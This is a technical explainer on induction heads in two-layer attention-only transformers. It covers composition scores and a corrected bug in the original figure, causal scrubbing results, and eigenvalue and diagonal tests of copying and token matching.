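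The attention scores that show when the two roles appear come from seed 1, and the evidence for the other seeds is indirect. Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the susceptibilities of each head over all repeated sequences and plotted them over training. In seed 1 these values change slowly from about step 2,000 and quickly from shortly before step 10,000. The curves for the other three seeds have similar shapes, particularly in layer 1. This suggests that the models learn induction at roughly the same time, but it doesn't show which head formed first.

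### Is one of each typical?

Six of the models have a published count for both roles. Seeds 2 and 3 of the Timaeus design each have one previous-token head and one induction head. Seeds 1 and 4 have two of each. The Redwood and ARENA models each have one previous-token head and two induction heads. This is closer to the model Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, where a single layer 0 head fed several induction heads.

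One head of each kind is therefore the minimum that works, but only two of the six models have exactly that. Most have a second induction head. None has more previous-token heads than induction heads, although seed 1 probably did for a while during training. The sample is small, and four of the models share a design. The ARENA model has twelve heads per layer instead of eight and still has only one previous-token head, so having more heads doesn't seem to be enough to produce a second one.

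The counts may not be final either. The second induction head in seed 1 appeared thousands of steps after the first, so seeds 2 and 3 might also have gained a second one with longer training.

The head numbers are arbitrary, since swapping all the weights of head 1.6 with those of head 1.7 would leave every prediction unchanged.

Some head numbers recur in the table. Head 1.6 is an induction head in seeds 1 and 3, and 0.1 is a previous-token head in seeds 1 and 2. But if the six induction heads in the four runs had landed on numbers at random, the chance of at least one repeat would have been about 90 per cent. Other head numbers have different roles in different runs. Head 1.0 is the induction head in seed 2 but predicts numbers and prices in seed 1, and 0.7 is the previous-token head in the ARENA model but helps to close brackets in seed 1.

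The numbering convention can vary within a paper. Hoogland and colleagues number layers and heads from 1 in one figure caption, so the induction heads 1.6 and 1.7 appear there as heads 7 and 8 of layer 2.

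## Does the first head feed the second through its keys?

A model can contain both a previous-token head and an induction head without one feeding the other. In the 2021 account, K-composition connects them, meaning that the induction head builds its keys from the previous-token head's output. This link is strong in both Anthropic's model and Redwood's. There is at least one other link between the layers, though, and the figure that first suggested otherwise contained an error.

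### Measuring composition from the weights

The residual stream that a layer 1 head reads holds, at each position, a token embedding plus the outputs of all the layer 0 heads. The query and the key are both linear in that sum, so the attention score between two positions splits into separate terms. With twelve heads in layer 0, the query and the key each have 13 possible sources, which makes 169 terms if we leave out position vectors. One term uses only embeddings, 12 combine a query from an embedding with a key from a layer 0 head, 12 combine a query from a layer 0 head with a key from an embedding, and the remaining 144 use layer 0 heads for both. The minimal induction circuit needs only the term that matches the current token's embedding with a key from the previous-token head.

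Composition scores are a quick way to find the heads that matter, because they can be computed from the weights without running the model. Elhage and colleagues define one score for each kind of composition. Below, (0) marks a layer 0 head, (1) marks a layer 1 head, and ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm of M.

| Kind | Score | What the layer 1 head builds from the earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | ‖W_QK(1) W_OV(0)‖ / (‖W_QK(1)‖ ‖W_OV(0)‖) | its keys |
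| Q-composition | ‖W_QK(1)^T W_OV(0)‖ / (‖W_QK(1)‖ ‖W_OV(0)‖) | its queries |
| V-composition | ‖W_OV(1) W_OV(0)‖ / (‖W_OV(1)‖ ‖W_OV(0)‖) | its values |

If the later head's keys read only from directions that the earlier head never writes to, the product in the first row is zero. The second row has a transpose because the query multiplies W_QK from the other side.

It is easy to misplace the transpose in a replication. The TransformerLens library treats residual stream vectors as rows and multiplies them by weight matrices on the right. With its matrices, the K-composition product is W_QK W_OV^T and the Q-composition product is W_OV W_QK, whereas the 2021 study has the transpose in the Q-composition formula. Someone who copies the study's K-composition formula into TransformerLens code would compare the directions that the two heads read from, which measures neither kind of composition.

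Random matrices typically score about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. This is because when two matrices point in unrelated directions, the expected squared norm of their product is the product of their squared norms divided by d. The baseline is 0.036 for the Anthropic and ARENA models, which have 768 dimensions, and 0.063 for the Timaeus model, which has 256. Raw scores from models of different widths aren't comparable without correcting for this baseline.

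Strongly linked heads can also score well below 1. A head in the Anthropic or ARENA model works through 64 dimensions. If two heads use all 64 equally and line up perfectly, they score 1/√64, or 0.125. A score near 1 is possible only if each head puts almost all its weight into a single direction, so 0.1 would be a strong link in these models.

Elhage and colleagues estimated the random level by simulation and subtracted it from the scores. They remark that most pairs of heads scored well below it, as if heads tended not to interact with each other. But they based this remark on the faulty scores, and it may not hold for the correct ones.

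### The error in the original figure

The original figure showed significant K-composition with one layer 0 head and no other significant composition. Chris Olah, who led the project, later published a correction alongside the study. The team's library for speeding up calculations with low-rank matrices had computed the wrong quantity.

W_QK and W_OV are 768 by 768 matrices, but each is the product of two much thinner ones. The K-composition product is W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier head. Moving W_Q^T to the back gives W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T, which is only 64 by 64. The two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so using the smaller one is a sensible way to save time when computing them. The library made the same kind of move before computing the Frobenius norm, but that norm depends on the order of the matrices.

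The effect is easiest to see with matrices of rank one. Let the later head's QK matrix be q k^T and the earlier head's OV matrix be o v^T. The earlier head then reads direction v and writes direction o, while the later head reads its keys along k and its queries along q. The correct product is

(q k^T)(o v^T) = (k·o) q v^T,

and its norm is |k·o| |q| |v|. After the reordering, only the single number (k·o)(v·q) is left, and its size is |k·o| |v·q|.

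Both versions contain k·o, which measures whether the later head's keys read what the earlier head writes. The faulty version also multiplies this by the overlap between v and q. In an induction circuit this overlap is large, because the previous-token head copies token identity and the induction head's query looks for token identity. Other kinds of K-composition don't require a large overlap.

In this example, three perpendicular unit vectors represent different information: t for the identity of the token at a position, p for the record of the preceding token, and s for some other property, such as whether a token is punctuation.

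| Link | v | o | k | q | Correct size | Faulty size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | t | p | p | t | 1 | 1 |
| K-composition for another purpose | s | p | p | t | 1 | 0 |
| No K-composition | t | s | p | t | 0 | 0 |

The second link is as strong as the first, but the faulty calculation misses it completely. The distortion is milder with real heads, because each works through 64 dimensions. For random weights with the dimensions used in 2021, the reordering shrinks the norm to about √(64/768), or 29 per cent, of its correct value. A pair whose v and q subspaces coincide can keep its full norm. Induction links would therefore appear up to three and a half times stronger, relative to other links, than they should.

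The correction describes the accidental measure as the overlap between the induction head's query and the subspace that the previous-token head "moved data into". That wording is loose, because the formula uses the query's overlap with v, the directions that the previous-token head reads from.

The bug also affects the eigenvalue test. As described earlier, Elhage and colleagues had defended that test against the charge of circularity by pointing out that a large product need not have positive eigenvalues. But in the rank-one case, (k·o)(v·q) is exactly the eigenvalue of the product, so the faulty score is its absolute value. The researchers had therefore partly selected heads for eigenvalues that were large in magnitude, without knowing it. Their defence still holds for the sign, because a norm discards the sign and the eigenvalues could have come out negative.

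The eigenvalues themselves were correct, because the reordering is valid for them. There is also a correct way to get the norm from small matrices. The squared norm of the K-composition product equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

(W_Q W_Q^T)(W_K W_O)(W_V W_V^T)(W_K W_O)^T,

in which every bracket is 64 by 64. A replication can use this as a check on a slower, direct calculation.

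### What the corrected figure shows

K-composition with the previous-token head is as important in the corrected figure as in the original. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a layer 0 head that attends to the last several tokens, presumably to match on more than one of them.

The original claim is therefore right that the previous-token head feeds the induction heads through their keys, but wrong that it is their only source in layer 0. The bug affected only the one diagram, so it doesn't change the result of the separate ablation, in which V-composition contributed little to the model's predictions.

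The team had picked this model because it looked like the simplest case of composition they could find, so other two-layer models are more likely to have extra links than fewer. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that the pair of heads is only the minimal way to build the mechanism, though many readers take it to be the definition. A layer 1 head could use any combination of earlier heads that provides information about what came before each position. The post argues that the two-head account is already incomplete for a two-layer attention-only model, and the corrected figure shows roughly the same thing.

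### What a high score leaves open

A composition score doesn't depend on where the earlier head attends. A layer 0 head with the same OV matrix as a previous-token head would have the same K-composition score even if it always attended to its own position. In that case, the key at B would contain a second description of B and nothing about the A before it, so the later head could not do induction. This case is plausible, since the Timaeus models all have a layer 0 head that attends almost entirely to its own position. A researcher also needs the earlier head's attention pattern to read a K-composition score as evidence of induction.

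The score also weights every direction in the residual stream equally, whether or not the model uses it. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, especially in wide models. Two heads could therefore score highly because they align in directions the embeddings barely use, even if the connection between them carries almost no signal.

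A link can carry a strong signal and still have no effect. If a layer 0 head writes the same vector at every position, it adds the same amount to every attention score for a given query. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the attention pattern doesn't change.

In the first Timaeus training run, the weights of the heads that later formed the circuit began to align before their attention patterns showed much sign of induction. Someone who looked only at the weights at that stage might have reported a circuit that did not yet work.

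A low score doesn't rule out a link either. Suppose two heads each spread their weight equally over 64 dimensions and line up perfectly in one dimension but not at all in the other 63. They would score 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than half the random level in a model with 768 dimensions. Yet one dimension may be enough for a simple signal. The heads would need about five perfectly aligned dimensions to reach the random level. So a figure in which most pairs of heads score below random doesn't show that most pairs never interact.

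Anthropic later used a measure that avoids two of these problems. It weights each earlier head's K-composition matrix, in token-to-token form, by the head's average attention to the previous token, then sums the weighted matrices and takes the trace. A head that attends elsewhere contributes little, and the trace would be negative for a matrix that made tokens avoid their own matches. In Anthropic's small models, this measure correlated well with how strongly heads matched prefixes on random text, which connects the weights to the heads' behavior in a way the composition scores alone could not.

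### What happens when researchers change only the keys?

Redwood's researchers report that K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the QK circuit of their induction heads. In their account, the previous-token head's OV matrix copies information about a token into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back to the usual space of token embeddings. In the rank-one picture, this is the path from t to p and back to t. They don't give composition scores for it.

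Redwood's causal scrubbing work includes a direct test, which changed only the keys of the two induction heads. The keys kept the information that head 0.0, the previous-token head, copies from the position immediately before, and everything else in them came from unrelated text. On a scale where 0 per cent means the induction heads receive only unrelated text and 100 per cent means the intact model, this version scored 79 per cent.

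This is better evidence than any composition score because it measures predictions on real text and is specific to the keys. Ablating the previous-token head would have been less informative, since that also removes its contribution to queries, values and the model's output. The remaining 21 per cent must depend on other information in the keys, which might come from other layer 0 heads or from head 0.0 when it attends to positions other than the previous one.

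The researchers ran the corresponding test on the queries, keeping only the embedding of the current token. That recovered 51 per cent, so the queries depend a good deal on layer 0, whereas in the simple account they come straight from the embedding. Much of the missing query information comes from layer 0 heads that attend to the current token, or to earlier copies of it, and so re-encode a token that the position already holds. The result therefore doesn't show that Redwood's model copies positions. This re-encoding is Q-composition, but it doesn't give the induction head the position to attend to. K-composition can still dominate the search for that position while Q-composition changes how the token being searched for is encoded.

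In the ARENA model, the K-composition route runs from head 0.7 to heads 1.4 and 1.10. Head 0.7 attends one position back, and the other two attend to the positions expected of induction heads on repeated text. These attention patterns establish the heads' roles but not the connection between them. Inferring the connection from the patterns is safer here than in GPT-2, because the ARENA model's position encoding rules out the main alternative to K-composition. The course's composition-score exercise examines the connection itself, subject to the limits above.

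Anthropic's experiment with blended keys, described earlier, altered only the keys, and that was enough to let a one-layer model use long context. The experiment can't show how an ordinary two-layer model gets shifted keys. The Redwood test is more relevant to that question.

### Copying a position instead of a token

Induction requires finding an earlier copy of the current token and moving forward one position. K-composition handles the step between positions first and compares tokens second, while the alternative reverses that order. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* describes both routes and calls the layer 0 head in the alternative a duplicate-token head.

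| Step | K-composition route | Q-composition route |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 head attends to | the position just before its own | an earlier copy of the current token |
| It copies | the token found there | the position found there |
| Layer 1 head compares | the current token with each position's recorded predecessor | the copied position, plus one, with each position |
| Layer 1 head attends to | the token after the earlier copy | the token after the earlier copy |

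A linear map can take each position to the next if positions are encoded as waves. Suppose two entries of the position vector for position n are the cosine and sine of 90n degrees. Rotating these entries by 90 degrees then takes each position to the next, for example from (0, 1) at position 1 to (−1, 0) at position 2. This encoding repeats every four positions, so a usable one combines waves of many lengths. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's W_QK matrix can apply such a rotation, and they use this to explain how a head can attend one position back, which is the first step of the K-composition route.

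#### When does the position encoding allow it?

The Q-composition route works only if a head can copy position information. Heads copy through their values, so this information must be in the residual stream when the layer 0 head computes its values. GPT-2 meets this condition by adding a learned position vector to each token embedding before layer 0.

The shortformer arrangement rules out the route through the second head's queries, which requires a layer 0 head to copy the position of the earlier A, because it keeps positions out of the residual stream. A layer 0 head could still find the earlier A by matching tokens, but it could copy only the embedding of A, which the current position already holds. Anthropic's 2021 models block the route in the same way. Rotary encoding, now the more common scheme, also blocks it, because it rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position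 and leaves the values unchanged.

A model can sometimes work out positions for itself. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, the start token's share shrinks as the text gets longer, so the head's output depends on the position. In principle, a deeper model could copy positions inferred this way. A two-layer model has too few layers, because a layer 0 head would have to infer the position, a layer 1 head would have to copy it to the later A, and a head in a third layer would have to use it as a query.

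Researchers can therefore more or less predict K-composition from the design of a two-layer shortformer model that has learned induction, but not how many layer 0 heads contribute to the keys, how cleanly the weights match tokens, or what else feeds the queries.

#### Do trained models use it?

The direct evidence comes from GPT-2. Anthropic's researchers report signs that an earlier head there attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position vectors into the current position. The induction head then appears to rotate the copied vectors by one step. GPT-2 has MLP blocks and many more layers than the models in this literature, so this shows at most that a larger model can learn this route.

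*Some common confusion about induction heads* mentions the same route in a footnote as another option for models with position embeddings, but reports no experiment on it. Elhage and colleagues also say that such models can use it.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* states that prior work found both mechanisms in two-layer attention-only models, but it adds no new experiments on such models. One of the two works it credits is the 2021 study, where the induction heads use K-composition. The paper's own experiments are on pre-trained language models such as GPT-2 and the Pythia family. They examine a resemblance between induction heads and the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, a psychological theory of how people recall lists of words. In that theory, a word brings back the context in which the person studied it, and the context then brings back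 neighbouring words, especially the ones that came next. The researchers show that this has the same structure as the Q-composition route, with context in the place of position.

They then fitted the memory model to the attention of individual heads, averaged by distance from the earlier copy of the current token. For the top 20 induction heads across twelve language models, the average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of free parameters.

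But a curve of this kind can't distinguish the two routes, because attention peaks one step after the earlier copy in both. Most of the twelve models, including the Pythia family, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, also use rotary encoding, which doesn't add positions to the residual stream. They therefore can't use the simple version of the Q-composition route, yet the memory model still fits their heads well. The researchers say it is unclear whether the memory model describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

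An intervention could determine which mechanism a particular model uses. In START A B C A, a duplicate-token head would write "position 1" at the last A, and the induction head would attend to position 2, where B is. If a researcher replaced that output with the one for "position 2", a model that copies positions should attend to C instead. A model that relies purely on K-composition should still attend to B, and would stop only if the researcher changed the record of the preceding token stored at B's position.

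A two-layer attention-only model with positions in its residual stream would be the right place to try this, because both routes would be available and no MLP blocks would complicate the result. Nanda's attn-only-2l is a promising candidate because it has learned position vectors and, as far as its documentation suggests, does not use the shortformer arrangement. Its training snapshots would also let researchers check whether one route appears first and the other later replaces it.

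## Do induction heads copy tokens, and do positive eigenvalues show it?

To copy a token it attends to, an induction head must raise that token's logit, and its OV circuit determines whether it does. The induction heads in Anthropic's two-layer model pass the eigenvalue test for copying, and Redwood's researchers report that theirs also copy. But a head can pass the eigenvalue test even if attending to some tokens lowers those tokens' logits.

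### The OV circuit as a table of tokens

Multiplying a head's OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a matrix from tokens to tokens:

M = W_U W_OV W_E

W_E turns a token into its embedding, W_OV turns the embedding into the head's output, and W_U turns that output into logits. The entry in row t and column s of M is the amount that full attention to token s adds to the logit of token t. The diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000, M has 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 10 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry.

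M covers only what the head reads from the token embedding. A layer 1 head also reads what layer 0 wrote at the same position, but that extra input seems to matter little for copying. When Redwood's researchers made the values of their induction heads depend only on the embedding, the heads kept 90 per cent of their contribution to the model's predictions.

### What a positive eigenvalue means

An eigenvector v of M with eigenvalue λ satisfies Mv = λv. It usually gives some tokens positive weights and others negative weights, so Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of it as two opposed groups, such as singular and plural words. If λ is positive, attending to this combination of tokens changes their logits in proportion to their weights in v, raising those of the positive group and lowering those of the negative group.

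If λ is negative, the head suppresses what it reads. Elhage and colleagues found some heads with large negative eigenvalues that mostly attend to the current token, and suspect these heads delete information from the residual stream. Complex eigenvalues usually mean the matrix rotates one combination of tokens into another.

Eigenvalue positivity summarises all this in one number:

positivity = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / (|λ₁| + |λ₂| + … + |λₙ|)

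Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the ratio is a real number between −1 and 1. A rotation by 90 degrees has eigenvalues i and −i and scores 0, while a rotation by 60 degrees scores 0.5.

The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries. A head with a positivity score above zero therefore raises tokens' own logits on average, weighting every token in the vocabulary equally.

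The reordering described earlier preserves the nonzero eigenvalues and greatly reduces the computation. M is the product of a tall matrix A = W_U W_O, with 64 columns, and a wide matrix B = W_V W_E, with 64 rows. If ABv = λv and λ isn't zero, multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA, which is only 64 by 64. The other eigenvalues of M, nearly 50,000 of them, are zero and don't affect either sum. The computation needed to find eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of a matrix's width, so using BA instead of M reduces it by a factor of several hundred million.

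### The original results

By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying heads, and reading the largest matrix entries by hand gave the same impression. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner of the plot, where eigenvalue positivity is high for both the QK and OV circuits.

These scores are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers found that the eigenvalues of their untrained OV circuits resemble those of a matrix of independent Gaussian noise. For a noise matrix of width n, positivity has a standard deviation of about 1.5/n, or 0.02 for a 64-dimensional head, so an untrained head should score very close to zero.

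One-layer models of this kind don't form induction heads, yet most of their heads copy. So positive eigenvalues in a head's OV circuit aren't enough to identify it as an induction head.

For one head in the two-layer model, 1.8, Elhage and colleagues also show copying on real text, though only in a few chosen passages from *Harry Potter*. They plot how much the head's output adds to the logit of the actual next token.

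### How a head can pass without copying

Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues show only "copying on average". A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to see the problem. Let M be [[5, −4], [2, −1]]:

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | +5 | −4 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | +2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the positivity score is 4/4 = 1, the highest possible. But attending to token 2 lowers token 2's logit by 1.

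This can happen because the eigenvectors aren't at right angles. They are (2, 1) for the eigenvalue 3 and (1, 1) for the eigenvalue 1, about 18 degrees apart. Token 2 is the vector (0, 1), which equals 2(1, 1) − (2, 1). The matrix leaves the first part unchanged and triples the second, which gives (2, 2) − (6, 3) = (−4, −1). The matrix maps each eigenvector to a positive multiple of itself, but the token is a difference between the two parts, and only the subtracted part grows.

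This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Attending to token 2 lowers token 1's logit by 4 and token 2's by only 1, so token 2 becomes more probable. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns gives a clearer counterexample, because the eigenvalues stay the same but attending to token 2 now raises token 1's logit by 2 and lowers token 2's by 1.

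Layer normalisation causes another difficulty, because its division step in effect multiplies each column of M by a positive number that depends on the source token and its context. Doubling the second column of the example makes the eigenvalues complex and cuts positivity from 1 to 0.61 without changing the sign of any entry. This difficulty affects the Redwood and Timaeus models but not the ARENA model.

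### Reading the diagonal and counting wins

Counting the positive entries on the diagonal is a more direct test. It takes one dot product of 64 numbers per token and would detect the −1 in the example, but it doesn't show whether other tokens gain more.

Suppose a head reads and writes each token along the same vector, (1, 0) for token 1 and (2, 1) for token 2. The entries of M are the dot products of these vectors, so M = [[1, 2], [2, 5]]. Its eigenvalues (about 5.83 and 0.17) and diagonal entries are all positive. But attending to token 1 adds 1 to token 1's logit and 2 to token 2's, because token 2 has the longer vector. The eigenvectors of M are at right angles, so this failure has a different cause from the one above.

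The length of token vectors also matters in practice. *An induction head in disguise*, a post about a model with 24 attention heads, reports that the norms of the embedding and unembedding dominated measurements of what a head copied. Its author calls eigenvectors "a dead end" because each one mixes all the tokens, so there is no single norm to divide out. The post instead uses the diagonal, where each entry belongs to one token.

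Top-1 copying accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of source tokens that raise their own logit more than any other token's. A random matrix over a 50,000-token vocabulary would have an expected accuracy of 1 in 50,000, so even a head that scores 10% is far above chance. Adding a constant to a column or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which entry is largest, so top-1 accuracy is more robust than positivity to changes that don't affect the predicted token.

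A copying test that accepts only the exact source token can be too strict, because a head that reads " car" and mainly promotes "car" without the space fails it. Elhage and colleagues therefore also suggest checking whether the source token is among the k tokens whose logits rise most. When they compared these measures on one-layer heads, all of them indicated copying, but they didn't consider any of them a fully robust definition.

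All the measures also give every vocabulary entry the same weight. A head that copies common words well could still get a mediocre top-1 score because it copies thousands of rare tokens poorly.

### What later work found

Anthropic's researchers later compared eigenvalue positivity with a score for the copying half of their behavioural definition, and the two correlated well across the heads of their small attention-only models. This is probably the best reason to treat positivity as evidence of copying despite the counterexamples. Trained heads could have had eigenvectors like those in the example, but in these models that didn't seem to make the measure unreliable. The correlation describes heads in general, so it can't guarantee that any particular head copies any particular token.

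The TransformerLens tutorial computes positivity for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers and MLP blocks. It does this once for W_OV alone and once for the full token matrix. The only high-scoring head it names is 11.11, in the last layer.

The two versions agree closely across heads, apart from some outliers that Nanda doesn't explain. W_OV alone tests whether a head writes back into the directions it reads from, while the full matrix tests whether reading a token's embedding raises that token's logit. The results would match exactly if the unembedding were the inverse of the embedding, but Elhage and colleagues point out that it needn't be. A replication should therefore say which matrix it used.

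In the 24-head model, the two highest positivity scores are 0.615 and 0.35. If all the eigenvalues were real, positive ones would make up about 81 per cent of the total magnitude in the first head and about 68 per cent in the second. A score of 0.35 would still be far outside the random range for a 64-dimensional head, so any line between copying and non-copying heads is partly a matter of choice.

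Redwood's researchers report that the OV circuit of their induction heads copies tokens, with some fuzzy matching of tokens that have similar meanings, but they give no figures for either. Elhage and colleagues describe similar behavior in one-layer models, where an attended token mainly raises its own probability and, to a lesser extent, the probabilities of similar tokens. Some effect on similar tokens is expected because a head with 64 dimensions can't represent 50,000 tokens as unrelated. It may also be useful, because a text containing "car" may well contain "cars" later.

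In larger models, separate heads seem to copy by meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from "concept induction heads", which attend to the ends of words that span several tokens. It identifies concept induction heads by intervening on heads and finding those that raise the probability of a word's later tokens, as a head that copies whole words should. The outputs of these heads represent words independently of language. A test based on the diagonal could miss such a head, because the head may promote a different token from the one it attends to. No one seems to have reported a similar split between heads in a two-layer attention-only model.

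### When two heads share the copying

The ARENA model has two induction heads, 1.4 and 1.10, which attend to the same places on repeated text. *See the circuit, then prove it*, an outline of the ARENA lesson, presents OV analysis as a check on whether a head writes the right content once it attends to a source position. Because the sum of what the two heads write is what matters, the exercises apply the top-1 test first to one head and then to both added together.

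Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "cats", "dog" and "dogs". One head copies only the animal, and the other copies only whether the word is singular or plural. When both attend to "cat", they change the logits as follows:

| Token | Head that copies the animal | Head that copies the number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| cats | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| dog | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| dogs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

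Neither head alone can pick out "cat", since each leaves it tied with another token. Together they pick it out, and the same is true for the other three words. Each head has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, and their sum has eigenvalues 4, 2, 2 and 0, so positivity is exactly 1 for all three matrices and can't distinguish the sum from either head.

A poor top-1 score for one head is therefore weak evidence against copying in a model with two induction heads. If the heads attend in the same way, they work like a single head with 128 dimensions, and their token matrices add, including the diagonals. Top-1 accuracies and positivities don't add, so a researcher has to recompute both for the summed matrix.

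Adding the matrices with equal weight assumes that both heads attend to the source token equally strongly, which can be checked in the attention patterns. In the first Timaeus run, the two induction heads formed thousands of steps apart, and one handled punctuation and special characters more than the other. If two heads are active in different contexts, the sum of their matrices describes a copying ability that the model seldom uses in full.

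Small models do learn to divide work between heads in this way. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models on a symbolic version of naming the person who receives something. A single-layer model solved the task perfectly by adding the outputs of two specialised heads. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* uses a task in which the right answer depends on a pair of numbers in the input, and its example solution also has two heads. Both tasks are artificial and neither is induction, so the results show only that training can produce a split between heads.

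### Does the result hold across seeds?

No one appears to have published eigenvalue positivity for several seeds of the same two-layer design. Anthropic compared eigenvalue positivity with the behavioural score across models of different depths, and the analysis of the four Timaeus runs used attention patterns, ablations and susceptibilities. The evidence that induction heads have strongly positive OV circuits therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic's models.

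Positivity would suit such a comparison well because it doesn't change when a run's heads are renumbered or its whole residual stream is rotated, so no one would have to align the runs first. The Timaeus seeds could also test whether heads share the copying, since two of them have one induction head and two have a pair. If paired heads do share it, each should have a lower top-1 score than the single heads in the other two runs, while the sum of each pair should score about as high as those single heads.

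## Is the diagonal of the query-key matrix clean?

An induction head has to find the right position before it can copy a token. In the 2021 account, the head compares the current token with the preceding token recorded at each earlier position. Multiplying out the weights expresses this comparison as a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. If the head matches every token with itself, the largest entry in each row lies on the diagonal.

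The diagonal is nearly clean in at least one small model trained on an artificial task. For models trained on text, the main published evidence is positive eigenvalues, which could occur even if many tokens match themselves badly.

### Building the matrix

Suppose the current token is a, and an earlier position holds a token that came right after b. The induction head applies its query weights to the embedding of a. At the earlier position, the previous-token head has written W_OV W_E b, and the induction head applies its key weights to that. The dot product of the query and the key is the attention score. Collecting the scores for every a and b gives

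G = W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_OV W_E

where W_Q and W_K belong to the induction head and W_OV belongs to the previous-token head. Most implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the head's dimension, which is 8 for a 64-dimensional head. This doesn't change which entry is largest.

In START A B C A, the scores at the last position come from row A of G. The position of B stores A, the token before it, so its score is G[A, A]. The position of C stores B, so its score is G[A, B], which is off the diagonal. Elhage and colleagues describe a matrix that matches equal tokens this way as the QK version of a copying matrix.

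G is only one term of the attention score. It leaves out everything else in the query and the key, and it assumes that the previous-token head attends only to the immediately preceding position.

### Reading it row by row

Softmax only compares entries within a row, which holds the possible sources for one current token. Adding the same number to a whole row changes nothing, so G[A, A] has to exceed G[A, B], regardless of G[B, B]. Elhage and colleagues mention that QK weights aren't comparable between queries, and that they saw no clearly right way to normalise them.

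Here is a matrix for three tokens:

| Current token | A on record | B on record | C on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| B | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| C | −15 | −15 | −11 |

The diagonal entries are 9, −2 and −11, and each is 4 higher than the other entries in its row. If the context contains one source of each kind, all three tokens therefore give about 96 per cent of their attention to the matching one. Someone looking only at the diagonal could wrongly conclude that the head matches A and avoids the other two.

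Taking the largest entry in each column gives the wrong answer, because that entry is always in row A. Anyone whose software stores the matrix transposed has to swap the axes before looking for the largest entry in each row.

Row offsets like these arise easily. If all the keys share a component, each query's dot product with that component adds a constant to its row. A column offset, by contrast, raises every query's score for one kind of source. Adding 5 to the middle column would make both A and C attend to the wrong position.

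### Eigenvalues and diagonal accuracy

Elhage and colleagues tested the query-key matrix through its eigenvalues instead of showing its diagonal. All the induction heads in their model scored high on eigenvalue positivity. As with copying, this shows only that tokens match themselves on average.

Row offsets are another problem for the QK version of the test. The example matrix has eigenvalues 4, 4 and −12, so its positivity is −0.2, even though it picks the right source every time. Subtracting each row's mean leaves the attention unchanged but changes the eigenvalues to 4, 4 and 0, which raises the positivity to 1. In a real model, subtracting the average key from every key has the same effect, and the eigenvalue calculation still needs only 64 by 64 matrices.

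The offsets evidently didn't hide the matching in Anthropic's model, since the scores were high anyway. But anyone who finds a low QK score in a replication should centre the rows before concluding that the head does no matching.

Diagonal accuracy, the share of rows in which the diagonal entry is the largest, avoids the problem because row offsets can't affect it. The ARENA course has students compute it for their two-layer model. The lesson outline *See the circuit, then prove it* presents QK analysis as a check on whether the weights favour the source that the explanation requires. It treats attention patterns as clues that need this kind of support, but sets no threshold for passing the check.

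The outline also describes the match in two ways that aren't equivalent. In one place, it correctly describes the head as attending to a position whose predecessor was the current token. Elsewhere, it describes the head as attending to an earlier token "with the same predecessor". Taken literally, the second description would put W_OV on both sides of the matrix. On a repeated sequence P A B … P A, the head would then attend to the earlier A and copy A instead of B.

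A head with middling accuracy on the diagonal can still perform well on random tokens. Suppose that in some row, ten of the roughly 50,000 other columns have larger entries than the diagonal. A block of 50 random tokens contains one of those ten only about 1 per cent of the time, so the head would nearly always find the right source. It would make more errors on ordinary text if the ten were related words, which tend to appear together.

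A high accuracy can also mislead, because it doesn't measure the margin. A match that scores 1 higher than each of 2,047 other positions has the highest score in its row but gets only 0.13 per cent of the attention.

### Into a new subspace and back

Redwood's *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes token information as moving into a new subspace and back.

If the round trip loses nothing, G[a, b] is the dot product of the embeddings of a and b. The diagonal then holds the squared length of each token's embedding, and the other entries measure how similar two tokens are. Those other entries can't all be zero, because the head has only 64 dimensions. The same limit applies to copying.

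Random vectors give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Two random unit vectors in 64 dimensions typically have a dot product within about 0.125 of zero, and the closest of 50,000 such vectors has a dot product of about 0.5 with a given one. If a match scores 10, then most other tokens score between −1.25 and 1.25, and the highest-scoring of them scores about 5. The diagonal entry is still the largest in every row, but in a context of 2,048 tokens, the other tokens' nonzero scores would lower the attention on a single match from about 91 to about 83 per cent.

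Real embeddings aren't random, and training can move the embeddings of the most important tokens further apart. Token vectors of unequal length make the diagonal less clean, as they do for copying.

### A model in which the diagonal is visible

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) examine these weights in the most detail, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They first trained a fairly standard attention-only transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no layer normalisation. It has 32 tokens and 32 positions, and the residual stream and each head have 2,048 dimensions.

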